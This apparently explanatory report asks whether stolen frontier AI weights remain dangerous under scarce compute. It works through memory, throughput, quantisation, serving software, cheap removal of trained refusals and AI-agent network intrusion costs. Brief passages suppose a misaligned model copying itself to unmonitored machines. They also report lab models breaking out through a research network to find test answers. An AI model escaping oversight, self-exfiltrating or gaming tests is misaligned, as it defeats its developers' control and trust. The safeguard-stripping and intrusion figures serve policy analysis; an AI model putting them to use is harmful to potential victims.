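# Does a stolen frontier AI model stay dangerous when computing power is scarce?

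## Stolen models and limits on computing power

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) mostly keep their weights secret and sell access instead, so customers send requests to the developer's computers and receive only the answers. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A stolen model is a copy of secret weights held without the developer's permission. The holder can run it, but only on suitable chips, which are expensive and, for some buyers, illegal to obtain. Some policy proposals treat control over chips as a second line of defence behind the secrecy of the weights, so it matters how much harm a holder with few chips can do.

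Training a frontier AI model is expensive, but copying its weights costs next to nothing. The US research organisation RAND (2024), which studied how to protect weights, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the type of chip that most large models run on). RAND puts the weights of a frontier model in the terabytes, about the capacity of a consumer hard drive. A transfer that large is easier to spot, which helps the defender a little during the theft but not afterwards.

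Running a trained model is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word. Each token requires a lot of arithmetic on the model's weights, which have to be held in the chips' fast memory. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. Many engineers know the architecture, and a thief might work it out from the weights.

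RAND estimated the price of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the computing involved was "negligible". It is negligible compared with the cost of training, but RAND's price comes from a market where chips are for sale. Someone who can get only eight chips is limited in how much inference they can run, however low the price per token.

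Someone who holds the weights can also avoid most of the developer's safeguards against misuse: trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Monitoring and bans work only while requests pass through the developer's machines. Refusals are part of the weights, but a little further training can remove them.

### Who might hold a copy

The holder of a stolen model might be a state, a criminal or terrorist group, or the model itself, if it copies its weights to machines its developer doesn't control.

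Nevo's team sorted possible thieves into five classes with very different budgets, which he described to Rodriguez and Harris. An amateur has a few days and up to $1,000, and a professional hacker after easy targets has perhaps $10,000. The third class combines large crime syndicates, which can spend up to $1 million on an attack, with insiders, who have less money but much better access. A routine operation by a capable state might cost $10 million, and a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states might have thousands of people and $1 billion. These budgets cover only the theft. A thief can sell or publish the model, and whoever then holds it may have far fewer resources than the thief.

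Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal list of seven points, begins with two reasons not to steal them. Reselling access to the public would be unprofitable because a state such as Russia lacks the GPUs and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. A rival would also learn little from the weights about how to build the next model, since they reveal little beyond the architecture, unless the developer had trained the stolen model on its own internal research documents.

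The remaining motives depend mostly on who would hold the model. A state gains most from a model that its developer has not yet released. Banerjee imagines one that makes AI research five times faster, which a lagging country could steal and use in its own laboratories. A terrorist group would want a model without refusals, for help with weapons. A criminal thief might hope to sell the weights to a government for $100 million or more, though Banerjee doubts they would sell for that much. Ideologues might publish the weights. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to do so, because its diplomatic relations would suffer once the world knew of the theft. A misaligned model, with aims its developer did not intend, might copy itself to an unmonitored cluster to act without constraint. It would start with no chips of its own, so it would have to rent them, steal them or get them from a human ally.

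A state that steals a model to speed up its national research programme needs the most computing power, and much more than a terrorist would, because it has to run a great many copies at once.

### Weights and chips as separate barriers

This difference poses a problem for the policy proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper borrows from nuclear non-proliferation and proposes three ways to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Compute security means knowing where the advanced chips are and stopping smugglers. Information security means guarding the weights and the research behind them. AI security means putting safeguards on the models that the public can use. A thief who has the weights can avoid those safeguards, so once a model is stolen, only compute security still limits its use.

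They do not expect to keep the weights secret from everyone. Keeping out a superpower's spies, they argue, could take years of extreme effort and would drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They aim instead for defences good enough to stop well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders. Nevo's experts disagreed widely about whether the most capable states could be stopped. Some thought ordinary good practice would be enough, while others thought nothing physically possible would be. Nevo rejects both views, but he shows that even insiders are hard to guard against. If fifty employees can read the weights, and each has a 98% chance of not leaking them, the chance that nobody leaks them is only a little over a third.

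So a lot depends on the chip barrier, but the main evidence that Hendrycks and colleagues give for it doesn't quite apply to a thief. They point to a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used on a model and its scores on standard tests, and conclude that controls on chips "substantially limit the capabilities of rogue actors". But the scaling laws behind that figure describe what it takes to build a capable model, and a thief has one that someone else already built.

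Their argument elsewhere that a collection of capable AI agents resembles a skilled workforce does apply. They write that a country's power will depend both on how good its models are and on how many chips it has to run them. Fifty chips can't do the work of fifty thousand, even with identical weights, so a shortage of chips limits holders of a stolen model who need a large volume of work.

Some harms require very little computing power. A group that wants clear instructions for a weapon, and some help when a laboratory step goes wrong, needs little inference. At RAND's price, a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words of conversation, costs under $5. Limits on chips would have to be almost total to interfere with that use. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to conceding this. They warn that publishing the weights of a model able to help with weapons of mass destruction would put that ability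 within reach of anyone, including terrorists, and they want states to agree never to release the weights of an expert-level virologist model. The warning makes sense only if terrorists could find enough chips to run such a model. The barriers of model security and limited computing power are therefore more separate than the nuclear analogy suggests. Scarce computing power may still prevent some harms after a model is stolen, but it was never much of a barrier to others.

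### How scarce is scarce?

"Little computing power" can mean very different things, so it helps to fix three levels of restriction:

- A **workstation** is a private machine without data-centre GPUs.
- **One server** is a single machine with eight data-centre GPUs.
- A **small cluster** is twelve such machines, or 96 GPUs.

Even the small cluster, with 96 chips, has less than one per cent of the tens of thousands that Hendrycks and colleagues describe for training a leading model. But it can still run many agents in parallel, because a single loaded copy of a model can serve many independent streams of work. For the workstation, the more basic problem is whether the weights fit into its memory at all.

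Whether a given limit on computing power matters depends on the attacker's binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits the harm they can do. A would-be poisoner with a working model but no laboratory skills is probably limited by skill, and a hundred more GPUs would change nothing. A gang running thousands of simultaneous frauds might be limited by chips or by ways of moving the money.

A stolen model's marginal harm is the harm it adds beyond what freely available models already allow. Banerjee notes that if open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months, stolen frontier weights have little marginal value. Nevo says that if a model can help someone do something terrible, it makes no difference to him that its developer has a better one a few months later. The two claims are compatible, because a newer secret model doesn't make the stolen one less dangerous, but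 the stolen one adds no marginal harm once an equally capable model is freely available.

Scarce chips affect the cost of one attack and the number of possible attacks differently, and arguments about stolen models often confuse the two effects. Suppose the holder of a stolen model has chips that produce R tokens per day across all parallel agents, and each attempted attack has a budget of B tokens, counting both those the model reads and those it writes. The holder can then make about R/B attempts per day. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successes is pR/B per day.

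Suppose the holder's chips produce 1,000 tokens per second, or 86.4 million per day, and one attempt takes 10 million tokens. The holder can then make between eight and nine attempts a day. With nine tenths of the chips gone, the holder can still make about 26 attempts a month. That reduces the harm by nine tenths if it comes from a steady flow of small successes, as in fraud, but may hardly reduce it if it comes from a single success that the holder can wait for.

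When p is small, even a holder who wants one success needs many attempts. At p = 0.02 the average is fifty, which takes about six days with all the chips and nearly two months with a tenth of them. The target may fix its weaknesses in that time. Some projects are too big for even a patient holder. One that needs 100 billion tokens would take a little over three years with all the chips and more than thirty with a tenth of them. So scarcity can rule an attack out, slow it down or leave it unaffected, depending mostly on B and on how long the holder can wait.

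### Leaks and thefts up to December 2026

The best-known leak of model weights is also one of the least alarming. In 2023 someone published the weights of LLaMA, a Meta language model that was at or near the frontier of its day. Meta was not trying hard to protect the weights. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the company had been giving them to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish them anyway. He thought the leak mattered mainly for what people learned afterwards, including that refusals added late in training are easy to remove. In 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral uploaded a model known as Miqu. Mistral had not tried hard to protect its model either. It had distributed Miqu loosely, and its chief executive responded to the leak by jokingly suggesting that the uploader credit the company.

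Later incidents have involved models that their developers did guard, and the word "leak" has become ambiguous. In April 2026 a handful of people in a private Discord chat used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because of its skill at finding security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes access to the running model, although its headline suggests stolen weights. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was located. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Such users need no chips of their own because the model runs on the developer's, but the developer can cut off their access, which it cannot do to someone who holds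 the weights.

A company can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means putting a very large number of questions to the model and training its own on the answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Moonshot AI, for instance, allegedly used output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. Distillation requires chips for training as well as for inference, so it is a poor option for anyone short of computing power. But if the company that did the training publishes the weights, others need chips only for inference.

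Some recent intrusions came closer to the weights, physically or organisationally. In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, found paths into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under twelve hours (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). Anthropic says the agents did not reach model weights or source code (AiSeek, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*, 2026). The same month, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI told reporters it had "no indications" that the engineer took weights (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

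Models have also broken out of test environments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, recount how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to KQED, the models moved from computer to computer through OpenAI's research network until they found one connected to the internet, then looked for the answers to the test they were taking. This break-in differs from a model copying its own weights to outside machines and continuing to run there.

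None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a closely guarded frontier model's weights, but such a theft could have gone undetected. A thief who published the weights would reveal the theft, and one who sold them might. A state that wanted the model for its own laboratories would keep quiet. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which analysts attribute to Russian intelligence, the attackers spent about 14 months inside government and company networks before anyone noticed.

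## What it takes to run one copy

Whether a stolen model will run at all depends on how much memory the holder's machines have. The memory's bandwidth, the amount of data the chips can read from it per second, limits how much text the model can produce.

### Fitting the weights into memory

Engineers call each number in the weights a parameter. One parameter usually takes up 16, 8 or 4 bits, which is 2 bytes, 1 byte or half a byte. The memory that a model needs is then

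memory = P × b + C

where P is the total number of parameters, b is the number of bytes for each, and C is working memory. Most of C goes on the context, the text that the model is currently working with, because the model keeps intermediate results for every token of it to avoid computing them again.

A model with 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits needs 1,000 GB for the weights alone. A common type of server has eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs with 141 GB each, a total of 1,128 GB, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide for users of a Bulgarian supercomputer. The model just fits, with 128 GB left for context and overheads. A model with 5 trillion parameters needs 5,000 GB, which takes five such servers, or three if the holder stores the weights at 4 bits. The small cluster could hold two copies of the 8-bit version or four of the 4-bit one.

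The developers of the leading closed models don't disclose their sizes, so the best check on these examples is a leading open-weight model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, and the company's model card for K3, *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters should take up 1,400 GB, but K3's files take up about 1,560 GB. The technical details in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* explain the difference. The attention layers and a few other parts stay at higher precision, and the 4-bit numbers come in groups of 32 that share a scaling factor, which also takes up space.

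That is too much for one H200 server. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models, says that K3 "can barely fit" on a server with eight B300s, a newer NVIDIA GPU. K3 needs sixteen of the slightly older B200s. So a holder with one server can run a model of this size only if the server is recent.

K3.1 Pro is also close to the frontier on some tests. In October 2026 Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A model evidently doesn't need much more than 3 trillion parameters to be that good at coding. The closed models may still be several times larger. Even a 4-bit copy of a model with 10 trillion parameters would fill most of the memory in five H200 servers.

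DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, closely resembles the 1-trillion-parameter example, so measurements of it are a fair guide to how the example would run. DeepSeek's model card lists 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives the size of the files as about 960 GB, with mixed precisions that average just under 5 bits per parameter.

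### The speed of a single stream

Most large models now use a design called mixture of experts. It divides most of the weights into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. K3, for instance, has 896 experts in almost every layer and uses 16 for each token (plus two that it always uses), so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. All the experts still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

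To write one token, the chips have to read every active weight once. That gives a ceiling on the speed of a single stream:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

Suppose 50 billion of the 1 trillion parameters are active, so that at 8 bits each the machine has to read 50 GB per token. Eight H200s, each reading 4.8 TB per second, can generate at most about 770 tokens per second. A workstation with enough ordinary memory for the weights might read 0.5 TB per second, which allows 10 tokens per second, or 864,000 tokens (about 650,000 words) a day. If the weights don't fit in memory and the machine has to read them from a fast solid-state drive at perhaps 10 GB per second, each token takes five seconds and the daily total falls to about 17,000 tokens.

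Real speeds are often far below the ceiling set by memory bandwidth. A user on Moonshot AI's discussion board reported running K3 on sixteen H200s at 16.8 tokens per second for one stream, 3% of the chips' maximum of roughly 560. That maximum is based on reading about 140 GB per token, rather than the 52 GB that 4 bits would suggest, because K3 stores a little over half of its active parameters at 16 bits. V4 Pro does better on newer chips. *DeepSeek V4*, an online guide to the model, cites 199 tokens per second on eight B200s, perhaps 15% of what their bandwidth would allow at 8 bits.

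The user blamed the low speed mainly on the H200's lack of circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which means it has to convert K3's weights as it goes. Speed is also limited because the layers have to run one after another and the GPUs exchange results within each layer. vLLM's team measured 118 tokens per second for K3 on sixteen GB300s, a variant of the B300. At that speed each of the 93 layers takes about 90 microseconds, so even very short delays add up. The team cut one preparatory step from 870 microseconds per pass to 34, which made the whole system 6% faster.

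Speculative decoding can exceed this ceiling. A small, fast model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass over its weights. On the same sixteen GPUs, this raised K3's speed from 118 to 370 tokens per second. It works best on predictable text, and each pass yielded about 4.7 tokens for code but only 2.6 for creative writing. But the small model has to match the large one closely, so a thief would have to train one or steal the developer's.

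### Many agents on one server

A server that generates a single stream of tokens spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory. Once the weights are loaded, the server can apply them to tokens from many streams in little extra time, so one copy of the model can serve many agents in parallel.

In a mixture-of-experts model the gain is smaller than it first appears, because different streams need different experts. With enough streams, each pass reads nearly all the weights. In the 1,000 GB example a full read takes 26 milliseconds, so the server can make about 38 passes per second. Each pass adds one token to every stream, so a hundred streams would together get up to 3,800 tokens per second, five times the ceiling for a single stream.

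SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T* reports that V4 Pro on H200s can run about 117 streams at 13 tokens per second each, or about 52 streams at twice that speed. The throughput per chip is consistent with a server of eight. The slower setting produces about 1,500 tokens per second in total, or 130 million a day. At that setting, a single server can keep more than a hundred agents working, each writing around ten words per second, much faster than anyone types.

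The table applies these figures to the three levels of restriction, for a model with 1 trillion 8-bit parameters, 50 billion of which are active. The daily totals for the server and the cluster come from the V4 Pro measurement, and the workstation's total is the most that one stream could produce.

| Level | Memory | Ceiling for one stream | Tokens written per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation | over 1,000 GB of ordinary memory | 10 per second | up to 864,000 |
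| One server | 1,128 GB | 770 per second | about 130 million |
| Small cluster | 13,536 GB | 770 per second | about 1.6 billion |

The server produces about 150 times as much output as the workstation, while the cluster produces only twelve times as much as the server. For a model of this size, the biggest proportional gain comes from replacing a workstation that uses ordinary memory with a single data-centre server.

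These totals leave out the tokens that a model reads, which count towards an attack's token budget but take much less computation. A model can process thousands of input tokens in one pass but writes its output one token at a time. Agents also resend their growing history to the model at every step, and the server can store the intermediate results for that history instead of recomputing them. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 7,855 tokens per second per GPU, input included, on a test that imitates coding agents, when each user gets 30 tokens per second. Eight GPUs at that rate would process 5.4 billion tokens a day. A token budget that is mostly input is therefore far easier to meet than the table suggests.

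Less polished set-ups produce far fewer tokens. The user with sixteen H200s got 147 written tokens per second in total from K3 over 54 streams, or about 13 million a day from two servers, although throughput was still rising as streams were added. Lambda, a GPU rental company, measured 298 per second on two B200 servers with 32 streams. K3 has twice as many active parameters as V4 Pro, which explains some of the difference. But a thief with poor software should probably still expect only a fraction of the 130 million.

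Memory for context can limit how many agents run at once before speed does. After loading K3, the same user had room for 308,608 tokens of context across all streams, enough for 54 short conversations but only three agents that each keep 100,000 tokens in context. An attacker whose agents work for hours on one target needs memory well above the minimum, or has to make the agents summarise and discard their history.

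### What fewer bits cost

Quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer bits each, helps with memory and speed at once. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the memory floor and doubles the ceiling for one stream. Discoverer's guide shows how much room this makes. Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model with 1 trillion parameters, takes up about 550 GB on the H200 server and leaves about as much again for context and overheads. (The guide labels those weights as 16-bit, which must be a slip, because they would then need 2,000 GB.)

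The loss of quality can be very small. NVIDIA (2026) converted K3 from one 4-bit format to another, cut much of its attention from 16 bits to 8, and ran six benchmarks before and after. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.2% to 92.8%, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell from 80.3% to 80.2%. Scores rose slightly on three of the other four tests, which suggests the differences are mostly noise. NVIDIA found much the same for V4 Pro, whose GPQA score fell from 89.5% to 89.3%.

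But neither test measures how much capability a model loses when its weights are converted from 16 bits to 4, because K3 and V4 Pro both started with most of their weights at about 4 bits. Moonshot also trained K3 to work at low precision, from the first stage of fine-tuning onwards. A thief may get 8-bit or 16-bit weights from a developer who didn't do this, and the model would then probably lose more capability in the conversion. Still, K3 is near the frontier with most of its weights at 4 bits. Developers who want to serve customers cheaply have good reason to train models this way, and anyone who stole such a model would benefit too.

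### Ordinary memory and slow links

Published speeds on cheap hardware mostly come from smaller models. For example, enthusiasts have run DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 285 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, at about 42 tokens per second for one stream. They used two DGX Sparks, small desktop machines whose chips share ordinary low-power memory. Together, the machines read a little over 0.5 TB per second, so the result is close to what the formula predicts at 8 bits, though speculative decoding helped somewhat.

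Helix's *SGLang vs DwarfStar vs vLLM+DSpark* describes a test of DeepSeek V4 on four RTX Pro 6000s, which are workstation GPUs. The model must have been V4 Flash, since V4 Pro wouldn't fit. A single stream ran at 39 tokens per second, and sixteen streams together ran at 349, or about 30 million tokens a day. A determined individual can therefore run a fairly capable model at a useful speed without data-centre GPUs, but the test doesn't show that they could do the same with a model several times larger.

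Running K3.1 Pro on a workstation would take about 1,600 GB of ordinary memory, and the machine would write fewer than four tokens per second. Adding two workstation GPUs would raise the ceiling to perhaps twelve tokens per second, or a million a day. That speedup is large for the amount of memory they add, because the GPUs could hold all of the weights that the model uses for every token, a little over 110 GB. The machine would then have to fetch only the experts chosen for each token, about 26 GB, from ordinary memory.

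A holder might also split the model across several machines when no single one can run it. If each layer is split across all the machines, they have to exchange results about twice per layer. With K3's 93 layers and a 50-millisecond internet delay, a single token would take more than nine seconds. If each machine instead holds a run of consecutive layers, a token crosses between machines only a few times. With three machines, the delay would add about 150 milliseconds per token. This limits each stream to six or seven tokens per second, but the machines can work on other streams while they wait.

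That arrangement sends little data between machines. K3 represents a token between layers as 7,168 numbers, which is about 14 kB at 16 bits. Later layers can also use the results of up to eight earlier blocks of layers, so the data sent per token could be nine times as large. Even at that size, an ordinary office network at 1 gigabit per second could carry nearly 1,000 tokens per second. Lambda's test split K3 this way between its two servers, although over a fast data-centre link. Slow links are therefore much less of an obstacle to running a model than to training one, provided that the holder's software can split the model by layers.

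### Rebuilding the missing software

Weights are useless without a program that applies them in the right order, and adapting a program to a new design can take a lot of work. Kimi K3 combines two kinds of attention with a new way of passing results between layers. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that "most of a serving stack's assumptions break somewhere". LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, another free program for running models, had help from Moonshot and NVIDIA. vLLM's team had to redesign how its program stores context and write new code for the format K3 uses for instructions.

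Even then, the software was unreliable at first. The user with the H200s tried vLLM in the first days after the release, but a fault made each GPU load about 130 GB of weights instead of 98 GB. That left no usable memory for context. An attempt to split the model by layers crashed. The user then switched to LMSYS's program, which worked after two small fixes.

A thief who took only the weights of a secret model would have no documentation and nobody to ask. In a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one commenter points out that the file would reveal a lot about the design, since it lists the size of every block of weights and probably a descriptive name for each. Another estimates that reconstructing the design would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many unpublished inventions it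 contains. That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but it does show that the difficulty depends on how much of the design is new. A small group could reconstruct a secret design made of familiar parts with some tedious work, but might fail if the design contained several new ideas.

Both commenters' estimates matter less if the thief also takes the code. The second commenter thinks a thief who can reach the weights would very likely get important parts of the code. It is also far smaller than the weights, so it is easier to smuggle out. A thief also no longer has to do all the programming by hand. Anyone can download K3, which Moonshot advertises for this sort of work, including writing the low-level programs that run on GPUs.

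The thief's program also doesn't have to be fast. Most of the work on vLLM went into speed, and a crude version that runs at a tenth of the speed still gives the thief a working model. The software that turns a model into an agent, by letting it run commands and see the results, is even less of a problem. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, K3 scored 67.5% with Moonshot's own agent software and 67.3% with a simple public alternative. On Moonshot's internal coding test, K3 did slightly better with a competitor's software than with Moonshot's.

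### Removing refusals

When Moonshot tested rival models on 80 coding tasks, some of them related to security, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused only one. Another 13 tasks triggered a fallback, which hands the request to a different model. The fallback is part of the developer's service and doesn't apply to a stolen copy, so a thief has to remove only the trained refusals.

The best-known price for that work comes from 2023, when researchers at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous uses of AI, trained Llama 2 further until it stopped refusing requests. Meta had put a lot of effort into the safety training of this open-weight model. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told Filan in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* that the retraining cost a couple of hundred dollars for the 13-billion-parameter version, which they called BadLlama, and no more than that for the 70-billion-parameter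 one. The retrained models could follow instructions as before.

Ladish thinks removing the safety training was so cheap because that training doesn't erase the harmful material the model learned from the internet, and only teaches the model when not to use it. He admits that he has no detailed account of the mechanism. Filan reasonably pointed out that if refusal is such a shallow habit, it should be just as easy to instil. Ladish answered that a developer has to make the model refuse in every language and format, while someone undoing the training doesn't have to cover them all.

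More recent evidence supports this, though it shows more about how common it is to remove safeguards than about what removal costs. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome.

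For a current frontier model, the main extra expense is hardware that can hold it during training. SemiAnalysis lists a retail price of $3 per GPU per hour for a B300, so a server costs about $580 a day and a cluster of 96 GPUs about $6,900. Even a full day on the cluster would cost little for anyone who could afford to steal the model. Someone with only a workstation could not train the model on it in a reasonable time, but could rent a larger machine once and then run the altered copy on the workstation.

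A developer can make the job harder by leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and the effect survived some later tampering. The method failed in a test on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues also doubt it could work for hacking, where the knowledge an attacker needs is hard to separate from what a defender needs.

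## What a network intrusion costs in computation

Breaking into computer networks is probably the misuse with the best published figures on how much computation it takes. Testers run an AI agent on a cyber range, a simulated network with no real users, and record how far it gets and how many tokens it uses. Most of the figures come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has published results for a weakly defended range and a hardened one.

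### A weakly defended network

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes ten runs per model, each of up to 100 million tokens. A full run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled at about the point Opus 4.5 reached. V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model from September 2025.

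Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in April 2026. AISI later reported that a newer version completed them in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Open-weight models have since partly caught up. *Sovereign by necessity*, a 2026 paper on export controls, cites a July test of Kimi K3 by the British and American governments. It concludes that intrusion into a weakly defended company network "is no longer confined to a small set of closed models", although K3's overall score is based on a single benchmark.

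A run with V4 Pro costs about a seventieth of a run with Opus, but the attacker can't use the savings to complete the remaining steps, because the model gets stuck. A cheap model does save a lot of money on tasks it can complete. On short hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4 Pro.

### A hardened network

Zero Energy is a much harder test. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with many of the protections that security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network has no deliberately planted way in. The agent gets no login and no instructions beyond the goal, which is to gain administrative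 control of the research division's Windows machines.

GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, reached that goal in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

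The better model needed less money and less time. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, reports a more extreme case. A newer model found a critical flaw in V8, a component of web browsers, in 13 minutes for $4.24, while the best model from eight months earlier missed it after 25 hours and $350. Xint sells this kind of testing and the result concerns one flaw, so it is weak evidence about the average, but it fits the pattern on AISI's ranges. Someone with few chips gains more from a better model than someone with many, because the better model gets more out of each token.

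### How success depends on the token budget

AISI and Irregular, another company that tests models for dangerous abilities, measured what happens when an agent may use far more tokens than testers usually allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the result. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so success rises with the logarithm of the budget:

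p(B) = p₀ + k × log₂(B ÷ B₀)

Here p₀ is the success rate at some reference budget B₀, and k is the gain from each doubling of the budget. AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Those budgets are about 4.6 doublings apart, so k is about 5.4 percentage points. Cutting the budget from 50 million tokens to 5 million then lowers the success rate by 18 points to 12%, which is two fifths of the original rate.

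This straight line is an average over many tasks, and a smaller budget reduces success more on the hardest ones. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an attacker who stopped at 10 million would fail at those. On most others, a smaller budget would lower the success rate, but not to zero.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined when models stop improving as they use more tokens. On 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models they studied were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving, apparently because it couldn't complete the next steps, and Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

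An attacker with few chips can still use 50 million tokens on one attempt by waiting longer, so the lower success rates apply mainly to attackers with a deadline.

Irregular proposes measuring the economics by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If every attempt uses its full budget of B tokens and succeeds with probability p(B), the expected cost per success is B/p(B) tokens. The table below extends AISI's illustration along the same line.

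| Token budget per attempt | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 0.4% | about 300 million |
| 3 million | 8.2% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

Each success takes the fewest tokens on average when the budget per attempt is moderate. Nearly every attempt fails on a very small budget, while many of the extra tokens in a very large one go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found the same pattern on difficult tasks. At large budgets, tokens per success rise less than the table shows, because successful attempts stop early. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

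The most efficient computing budget for each attempt also depends on how much the attacker cares who the victim is. Short attempts succeed mostly on the easy tasks, which suits a criminal who will take any vulnerable company. A spy who wants one particular network can't switch to an easier one and may need long attempts.

Many short attempts are also a poor substitute for one long one when the work builds on itself. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with many short ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens up helped least on tasks such as software engineering, where the agent works in an environment that keeps its changes. They didn't test hacking, but a network that an agent is breaking into also keeps the agent's changes.

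### Converting tokens into hardware time

The time needed to process 100 million tokens on the attacker's own machines depends on which tokens AISI counts. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, count everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. The history that an agent resends at every step presumably counts each time.

The timing of the Zero Energy runs supports this reading. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run works out to about 1,300 tokens per second, far more than any single stream could generate in the hardware tests described earlier, so most of the tokens must have been input.

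Suppose the model writes one token in fifty and reads the rest. In the Zero Energy run, it would then have written an average of 26 tokens per second, including pauses, which is believable for a hosted model. In a 100-million-token run, it would write 2 million tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, the software replaced earlier history with a summary once the history exceeded 130,000 tokens. If the history averages half that length, the model reads the other 98 million tokens over about 1,500 steps and writes about 1,300 tokens in each, which is also plausible. But the true share of written tokens could easily be one in twenty or one in a hundred.

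The rest of the calculation uses the earlier example of a model with 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits, 50 billion of them active. It assumes that

- a server writes 100 tokens per second when it works on a single run;
- a workstation writes 5 per second, half its theoretical ceiling;
- both machines store the intermediate results for the history, so that only about 3 million of the read tokens need fresh computation;
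- the workstation can do 10 trillion arithmetic operations per second.

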